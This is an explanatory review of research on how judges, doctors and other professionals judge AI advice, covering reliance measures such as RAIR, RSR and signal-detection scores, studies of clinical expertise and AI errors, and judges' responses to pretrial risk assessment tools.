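# Training people to evaluate AI advice: what is known about judges, doctors and other professionals

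## What does it mean to judge AI advice well?

Judges, doctors, caseworkers and other professionals increasingly make decisions with AI advice, which is a recommendation, score, diagnosis or draft from an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has outlined a suspicious region. A judge setting bail may see a score from a statistical risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The person still makes the final decision, and the usual reason is that people can catch the system's mistakes.

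Lawmakers also rely on people to judge AI advice well. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum's summary, overseers should understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override it when necessary.

Experiments on whether professionals can judge AI advice well, and whether training helps, need a way to score people. The obvious scores are misleading. For example, a person can catch more of an AI's errors simply by rejecting more of its recommendations, but if the AI is usually right, that person will make worse decisions than before.

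### The standard experiment

Researchers mostly use one study design. A participant decides a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then decides again, free to keep or change the first answer. The design comes from older work on advice between humans, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the "judge-advisor framework". The "judge" is anyone who receives advice and has to act on it, in court or elsewhere.

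Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version with 348 crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for small payments. In one of the tasks participants read eight facts about a defendant from Broward County, Florida, among them age, past offences and the current charge. They predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then came the AI's prediction with a short explanation, a check that the participant had read it, and a final prediction with a new confidence rating. Tsuchiya and Baba chose AI models that were right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases, or 70%, and tasks on which unaided people score 60 to 70%. (Some participants saw several AI advisers at once, which was the real subject of the study.)

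The unaided first answer helps show whether the AI's advice changed the person's decision. If a doctor and an AI both wrongly call a tumour benign, the AI may have misled the doctor, or the doctor may have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can tell which happened without a record of what the person thought before the advice arrived. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, need the first answer to work out how well an ideal decision-maker could have combined the person's information with the AI's.

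Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many decision-makers see the AI's advice together with the case and never form an unaided view. They add that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. A judge who opens a bail file with the risk score on top has no first answer to cling to, so the two-step experiment, in which people answer before seeing the advice, may make them look more independent of the AI than they would be at work.

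The participants are a bigger worry. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured how well people used AI advice. Twenty used a multi-step design, and 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers. The evidence about these measures therefore comes mostly from people with no professional knowledge of the task and little at stake.

### Four outcomes and the words for them

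In a yes-or-no task the advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance, wrong decision |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, wrong decision | Correct decision |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires judging advice case by case. Someone who accepts all advice never rejects correct advice but accepts every piece of wrong advice, and rejecting all advice has the opposite problem.

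Nobody manages this on every case, so researchers have looked for standards that people might meet. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) propose that people rely on the system in situations where it is more accurate than they are. Schemmer and colleagues set a harder standard, which their own participants did not meet. It requires the final decisions to be more accurate than those of either the person or the AI alone.

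Training people to spot an AI's errors can help only when those errors have a pattern that a person could recognise. Schemmer and colleagues call such errors systematic and distinguish them from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI, and not to judge individual cases.

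Two further terms describe tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself; the AI Act uses the term more loosely, to mean too much trust in AI outputs. Over-reliance, by contrast, is an outcome in a particular case, and it can have other causes. A doctor may check a wrong diagnosis carefully and still accept it because they lack the knowledge to spot the error. Conversely, someone who never checks does not over-rely as long as the AI is right, so the habit goes unnoticed until the AI makes a mistake. A warning to be careful might help the person who does not check, but it is hard to see how it would help the doctor who already checked carefully.

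Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount or ignore advice because an algorithm produced it. Raees and Papangelis trace the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Tsuchiya and Baba expect it especially in tasks that feel like matters of personal judgement, such as predicting whether someone on a speed date will want to meet their partner again. Automation bias tends to produce over-reliance and algorithm aversion under-reliance, but one wrong decision of either kind is not evidence that someone has the tendency.

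### The usual measures

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice they receive, regardless of whether the advice is good. A judge who first puts the chance of a missed court date at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of one means the person adopted it outright.

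Two common measures for yes-or-no tasks have the same gap. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define them as follows:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to match the AI}}{\text{first decisions that differed from the AI}}$$

Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who follow an AI's advice equally often, here 70% of the time, can differ widely in accuracy. If the AI is right on 7 cases out of 10, a person who follows only those 7 recommendations scores 100%. A person who follows all 3 wrong recommendations and only 4 right ones scores 40%. A person who accepts 70% of the advice with no idea which of it is right will average 58%, worse than the AI alone.

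Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for correctness. Both cover only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

$$\text{relative AI reliance (RAIR)} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

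RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect evaluator scores 1 on both. The experiment that introduced them shows why we need to read them together. About 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

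In the group without highlights, people seldom switched to the AI's answer, and whether it was correct made almost no difference. They switched in 28.1% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong (an RSR of 71.9%) and in 29.6% of those in which it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest it was high because they seldom switched at all. With highlights, the two rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, which suggests some ability to tell right from wrong advice, though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

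So there are two things to separate. Discernment is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The acceptance threshold is how readily a person accepts advice in general, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out a signal from noise, gives each a number. Researchers who apply it to advice, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), start from two rates: the hit rate H, the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

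$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discernment. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion c measures the acceptance threshold. It is negative for someone who accepts advice readily and positive for someone who is hard to convince. Both formulas assume, for convenience rather than because of evidence, that the person's impressions of right and of wrong advice vary by the same amount.

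Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) reverse the scheme in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, which applies signal detection to overseers whose job is to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. If a caught error counts as the hit, d′ stays the same and c changes sign.

Someone who ignores the AI completely can still get a respectable d′. Suppose a person never looks at the advice, gets 70% of cases right unaided, and does equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. Their final answers will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of 1.05. Calculated over all cases, d′ mixes people's knowledge of the task with their judgment of the advice. Researchers need the unaided first answer to separate the two.

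Published error rates also need careful reading, because the same behaviour can produce quite different percentages depending on the formula. Some studies divide the number of cases of over-reliance by the number of times the AI's advice was wrong. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides it by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated doctor calls diagnoses 80% certain, about 80% of them are correct. (The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, partly reflects calibration.) Calibration matters for advice because people weigh their confidence in themselves against their confidence in the AI. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Gaole He's 2025 doctoral thesis, reports a series of such experiments and concludes that misjudging the AI's competence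 can lead to over-reliance, while misjudging one's own can lead to under-reliance. But calibration does not guarantee discernment. Someone who rates every piece of advice from an 80% accurate AI as "80% likely to be right" is perfectly calibrated but has not identified which pieces are wrong.

All measures that depend on correctness require someone to know the right answer. Experimenters can choose cases where the answer is known, but courts often cannot, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have returned to court.

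### Why a trust questionnaire measures none of this

Asking people how far they trust an AI is much easier than testing them on dozens of cases. Schemmer and colleagues did both, and had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that the highlights had no effect, but RAIR rose by nine points.

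Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, and reliance is what a person does with a piece of advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A caseworker with forty files to review in an afternoon may follow a score she distrusts, and a doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool may still overrule it for a patient he knows well.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people with higher scores on a scale of trust and belief followed the AI's recommendation more often. The correlation was 0.425, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in following unexplained. Even if trust perfectly predicted how often people follow advice, it would reveal little about their discernment, which is the difference between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A single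 rating of the system cannot capture that difference. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

### An AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. A caseworker accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. She gets 72 cases right by accepting right advice and another 8 by rejecting wrong advice, since rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer means giving the right one. Her total is 80, the same as the AI alone.

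Her employer now sends her on a course. Consider two ways it might turn out.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80 |
| Course that only makes her more sceptical | 75% | 36% | 1.03 | −0.16 | about 73 |
| Course that improves her discernment | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86 |

The sceptical course cuts her over-reliance from 60% to 36%. In every hundred cases, she now catches about 13 of the AI's errors instead of 8, but she also rejects 20 correct recommendations instead of 8, so she makes seven more wrong decisions overall. Her d′ has not changed, and the course has only made her reject recommendations more often.

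After the course in discernment, she accepts as much right advice as before but only half as much wrong advice, and makes six more correct decisions. Her threshold also shifts a little, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of better discernment. If her discernment had improved by the same amount and her threshold had not moved, she would accept about 95% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong, and get about 87 cases right. Her over-reliance would fall less than it did on the sceptical course (to 45%, against 36%), but she would make about 14 more correct decisions than after that course. A fall in over-reliance, reported alone, therefore doesn't show whether training worked or which of two courses worked better.

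Finding the ideal threshold would hardly improve her results on its own. With a d′ of 1.03, the best possible threshold would have her accept the AI's advice more often than her starting threshold did, and she would make between 81 and 82 correct decisions.

Whether scepticism does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. If the same caseworker used an AI that was right only half the time, the sceptical course would raise her score from 65 to about 70. The course breaks even when the AI is about 62% accurate. Researchers often include extra AI errors in their experiments so that they have enough to study. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. A course that only made people more suspicious could improve their scores in an experiment like that and still do harm at work, where the AI is more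 accurate.

It also matters whether all wrong decisions are equally bad. The sceptical course removes about 5 errors that come from following the AI and adds 12 that come from overruling it. An institution might still want the course, but only if it considers wrongly following the AI at least two and a half times as bad as wrongly overruling it.

Scores that pool right and wrong advice can mislead by rising even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on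 Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a starker case, in which participants whose explanations included examples accepted more of the right advice (a higher RAIR) but also more of the wrong advice (a lower RSR).

### Training the person, changing the display, improving the AI

Training is only one route to more correct decisions. An employer can also buy a better AI or change how the advice appears, for instance by adding reasons to it or by withholding it until the person has committed to an answer. If the AI in the example were right on 90 cases and the caseworker kept her original habits, her total would rise from 80 to 85 without her learning anything, nearly as large a gain as from the course in discernment. But her habits might change with the new AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and others in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less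 accurate ones.

Distinguishing the three routes matters because their benefits last under different conditions. A gain from the display may disappear when the caseworker moves to an office with different software, while a gain in her own discernment could, in principle, go with her. If an experiment gives people a tutorial and a new display at the same time, researchers can't tell which one helped. To attribute a gain to training, they have to keep the AI and the display the same for everyone, vary only what people have learned, and report how much right advice and how much wrong advice each group accepted.

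## Does expertise in a field help people catch an AI's errors in it?

An institution that has a doctor check a diagnostic AI assumes that someone who can diagnose the disease will notice when the AI gets it wrong. Experiments, nearly all on doctors, only partly support this assumption. In several, experienced doctors follow wrong advice less often than trainees do. But experienced doctors often reject more of the right advice too, sometimes so much that less experienced colleagues perform as well or better.

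The broadest survey, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), covers 45 studies published up to May 2025, each of which tested at least 30 health professionals. Researchers examined expertise more often than any other factor, in 34 of the 45 studies. Most of those 34 measured it by years of practice or level of training, so a "non-expert" here is usually a junior doctor rather than a lay person.

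| What the studies compared | Number of studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 17 | Similar in 9, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | 5 | Lower among experts in 4, no relationship in 1 |
| Acceptance of the advice | 10 | Lower among experts in 5, no clear relationship in 5 |
| Following wrong advice | 2 | Lower among experts in both |

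A larger gain for non-experts in the first row isn't evidence that experts used the AI badly. A trainee who gets half the cases right alone has far more to gain from a good AI than a professor who gets 80% right, however well either of them judges the advice. The third row pools right and wrong advice, so it reflects how readily people accept advice, not how well they tell right advice from wrong. Only the last row gives direct evidence on whether experts catch errors, and it is based on two studies.

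Those two studies favour the experts. But Jackson and colleagues also report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured its effect, and they warn that clinicians of all experience levels may fail to spot it. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

### Where experience protected people

In the best-known experiment on this question, a simulated study called *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram was after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was right, both inexperienced and very experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these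 cases wrong, on a task they could do well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large the harm is in practice.

A smaller experiment found that expertise gave nearly complete protection against the AI's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging reports. The cases were fictional and generated by ChatGPT, and two radiologists had checked them and decided the correct answers. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in one version and wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years of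 training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

When the estimates were right, the early-stage residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year, in 77.3% of cases. When the estimates were wrong, they did so in 45.3%. The advanced residents' rate changed little, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate suggested a lower risk, the early-stage residents' rate fell from 92% to 48%.

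The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5, which comes close to a direct measure of discernment. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. Suspicion of the AI alone doesn't explain the advanced residents' low ratings for wrong estimates, because they rated right ones higher than the early-stage residents did.

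The errors were fairly easy to spot, however, because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read reports that already described the findings. Someone who has to find the lump on the scan has less information to check the estimate against. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of two more years of training from that of the breast rotation, which gave residents practice at the same task.

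Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians. They asked 21 clinicians to judge from records whether a child had autism, in some cases with software that suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that the two groups together made only ten decisions under wrong advice. The trained clinicians were also no more accurate when the software was right (56.25%), as one would expect if they had mostly ignored it.

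### Doctors who held steady in dermatology

The largest recent study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), had a similar main result. It tested 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 lay people. The physicians and students looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI's prediction was right for about 79% of the images.

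Wrong AI predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI erred.

The physicians may have resisted the AI's errors, but their steady accuracy doesn't establish that they did. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one suggested by the AI would have accepted wrong advice with no change in the accuracy score.

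The comparison with the students is more informative, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted as "deferential" anyone who misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to fall into this group, after adjustment for other differences. But this measure partly reflects skill, because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who couldn't have diagnosed those images anyway would count as deferential without having listened to the AI. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did whether it was right or wrong, which, taken alone, points to a difference in the threshold for accepting its advice.

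The physicians' use of correct advice has received less attention. With the AI's help, their first-choice accuracy rose by 21.5 points, to about 33%. A physician who had copied the AI would have scored about 79%. Their accuracy over all three diagnoses rose to about 60%, so in many cases they seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. A cautious doctor might well do that with a real patient and order a test. But the group known for resisting the AI's errors also passed over much of its correct advice.

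The lay people had an easier task, telling a harmless mole from a melanoma, so their results can't be compared directly with the physicians'. When a language model explained the AI's prediction in plain words, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, so their overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points. People who can't check an AI's advice can still improve their accuracy quite a lot by following it, as long as the AI is usually right.

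### Where experience had a cost

The clearest evidence that expertise can be a disadvantage comes from outside medicine. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore compared lay people with national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than the lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also discounted advice from other people and mostly kept their first answers, so they don't seem to have disliked algorithms in particular.

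In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become malignant. Experts significantly more often than non-experts changed a correct decision to an incorrect one despite correct advice from the AI (p = 0.042). Roser and colleagues suggest the reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms.

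That finding rests on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. The p-value matches a comparison of changed decisions only. When the AI's advice was correct, 5 of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. Among all correct first decisions that the AI agreed with, experts changed 2.7% for the worse and non-experts 1.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who watch a difficult video twice will also sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

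The same data contain a more useful comparison, of how people responded when they and the AI disagreed.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Wrong at first, switched to right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right at first, switched to wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Correct with AI | 74% | 75% |

The experts gave up right answers for wrong advice about as often as the non-experts did. They may have been less likely to accept right advice, though a gap of this size could also be chance. They switched in 28% of cases whether the advice was right or wrong, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart. The AI was right in 57 of these 75 disagreements, so the experts would have had 57 correct answers if they had followed it every time, but they finished with 29.

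These experts were only slightly better than their colleagues without the AI, but they were consistently more confident. When Roser and colleagues interviewed participants about correct advice they had rejected, many could say only that it "did not feel right". The expert group was very small, and its exact size is unclear. The paper reports four experts, but its table lists 282 decisions for them, which is closer to what six people would have produced.

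### Better discernment or a higher threshold

Experts may have good reason to be hard to persuade. Suppose a person and an AI give yes-or-no answers, and that their errors are independent. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, then when they disagree

$$P(\text{AI is right}) = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p) + p(1-a)}$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements. That falls to half when the person is as accurate as the AI, and to 31% when the person is right 90% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time should therefore usually keep their own answer when the AI disagrees, even if they can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. But an expert who is right only 60% of the time and does the same will reject many correct answers.

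This partly explains why the studies disagree. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that expertise most directly predicts how readily clinicians accept recommendations, and that whether this helps depends on how good the clinicians are compared with the AI. They think the overall pattern makes some sense, since the doctors with the least to gain from the AI also trust it least. They are less optimistic about individual recommendations, because clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

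A study of ear disease lets us see threshold and discernment separately. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again, this time with answers from an AI that was right on 95 of them.

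Alone, the professors were right on 78.7% of images, the senior residents on 65.0% and the junior residents on 54.4%. With the AI, the senior residents did best, at 93.8%, followed by the professors at 89.7% and the junior residents at 86.6%. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors' extra scepticism doesn't seem to have helped them. After rejecting the AI's answer, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, about the same rate as the senior residents (14 of 30), though well above the junior residents (8 of 48).

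But the share of rejections that turn out right is a poor guide to discernment, because it depends on how much wrong advice there was to reject, and here there was very little. Discernment depends on how often doctors accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The published counts give these rates only within a range, because they don't always show whether the advice was right. If a doctor rejected the advice and was right, or accepted it and was wrong, the advice was wrong. But if a doctor rejected the advice and was wrong, the AI could have been right or wrong, since there were three possible diagnoses.

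| When the AI contradicted the first diagnosis | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76–79% | 13–15% |
| Senior residents | 90–94% | 20–26% |
| Junior residents | 82–85% | 36–53% |

Taking the midpoint of each range gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the professors, 2.2 for the senior residents and 1.1 for the junior residents. The criterion c is about 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, respectively. On these figures, the junior residents were the worst at telling right advice from wrong. The professors were about as good as the senior residents but harder to convince, and because the AI was right on 95 images out of 100, this led them to reject a lot of correct advice.

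These estimates are rough because only three professors took part and all the wrong advice concerned the same five images. Some apparent rejections may also be noise. Across the three groups, doctors changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 changes to people reading the same image differently on different days. This could equally explain the abandoned decisions in the Barrett's study.

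Still, the studies are easier to reconcile when discernment and threshold are considered separately. The breast-imaging residents became more discerning with training. Senior residents in the ear study may also have been more discerning than junior ones, though the evidence is weaker. The national security professionals and the ear professors had a higher threshold. The Barrett's experts were hardly more skilled than their colleagues when working without the AI, and were not visibly better at judging it.

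Discernment may come from skill at the exact task, while seniority by itself may mostly raise confidence. The ear professors don't fit this explanation neatly, since they did much better than the senior residents when working alone. Further experience may add little for people who are already specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found no correlation between 61 dermatologists' experience and how much they gained when the AI explained its predictions (−0.08, p = 0.55).

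### What an expert knows, and what is missing

An expert can reach an answer without the AI and compare the AI's advice with it. Much of this ability comes from stored patterns that link a disease to its causes and signs, which Sánchez, following earlier research on clinical reasoning, calls illness scripts. A doctor with a good script for Lyme disease can notice that the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit the rash, while a student without one has nothing to check the diagnosis against.

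Expertise also gives people a way to test an explanation. Xu told Adam Zewe of MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts may use its explanation to form their opinion. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, he adds that the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces less experienced users. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded diagnoses and confidence, not how people reached them. Xu's account also assumes that doctors have a diagnosis in mind before the advice arrives, and physicians in the study tended to defer more when they saw the AI's answer first.

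A doctor can't learn from either kind of knowledge where a particular AI goes wrong. A dermatologist knows which rashes are hard for dermatologists, but different rashes may be hard for the AI. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. A doctor who assumes that the AI has trouble with the same images as doctors do will doubt it on subtle cases, where it is strong, and may trust it on a textbook rash with a stray object in the photograph.

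The Barrett's study contains a clue to the AI's errors that medical knowledge would not supply. The AI marked suspicious tissue with a coloured overlay, which sometimes stayed on the screen and sometimes flickered. The overlay had been stable in 82.2% of cases where doctors changed a wrong decision to a right one, but in only 37.5% of cases where they changed a right decision to a wrong one. Flickering seems to have been a sign that the AI's advice was less reliable. An endoscopist could learn to use that sign, but only from this system, and it might mean nothing in another.

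Experts also need to know how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. On average, access to the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues report that a related paper by members of the group found the same. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the radiologists' estimates with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same information. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent when they often weren't.

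A made-up case shows how the mistakes work. For two independent pieces of evidence, the rule for combining them is

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \text{strength of own evidence} \times \text{strength of the AI's evidence}$$

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times as likely it is to appear if the disease is present as if it is absent. Suppose one in five patients of a certain kind has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The odds become 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Without the radiologist's input, the AI also estimates a 50% chance from the same X-ray, so its evidence has a strength of 4 too.

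Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, and an AI then also reports pneumonia. If the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed, its evidence multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the chance to 80%. A radiologist who treats that evidence as half as strong, multiplying the odds by only 2, stops at 67%. But if the AI has reacted to the same shadow, it adds no evidence and the chance is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 80% and is much too sure. No general rule such as "trust the AI more" corrects both mistakes, because one calls for more weight on the AI and the other for less. The radiologist has to know what the AI is responding to, and radiology doesn't teach that.

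Physicians don't always learn on the job to catch an AI's errors, even when they can see how their decisions turned out. Among 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found none that gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI.

None of these experiments tested judges, and the results may apply less well to them than to other doctors. The doctors had trained to recognise the diseases that the AI was diagnosing, and had often learned from a biopsy or the course of the illness whether their diagnoses were right. Judges are trained in law, but predicting whether a defendant will return to court is a different skill, and they get less feedback on it. Legal knowledge should help a judge notice that a risk score counts a conviction that an appeal court has since overturned. It is much less clear that it would help a judge notice a bad prediction based on an accurate record.

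## How do judges respond to algorithmic advice?

Kentucky has scored defendants with an algorithm since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so researchers can study how American judges respond to such advice in real cases. The main field studies come from Kentucky, Virginia, a large mid-Atlantic city and Dane County, Wisconsin. In all four, judges took some notice of the advice but often overrode it. It is much harder to establish whether they were right to do so.

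### What the tool gives a judge

A pretrial risk assessment tool turns facts about a defendant into points and adds them up. In the version Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, has nine risk factors covering age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It gives the judge a score from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

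Risk scores don't include a recommended decision, so many courts add one. In Dane County, a fixed formula combines the PSA's scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate. The resulting recommendation is either cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit to get out of jail, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes hears from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

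Virginia's courts began using a sentencing tool in the early 2000s to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Those who score below a cutoff are recommended for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, but the judge makes the final decision.

### How far the advice moves judges

Recommendations can change decisions even when they contain no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a June 2011 Kentucky policy that recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The state calculated risk the same way before and after the policy. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50% compared with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation.

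Some of that rise may have come from judges looking at the scores for the first time, since the policy also required them to do so. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributes a 30 to 40% increase in lenient bail near the cutoff to the recommendation itself. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, and judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a score. Albright's explanation is that when there is a recommendation, some of the blame for a crime committed by a released defendant falls on whoever designed it instead of on the judge.

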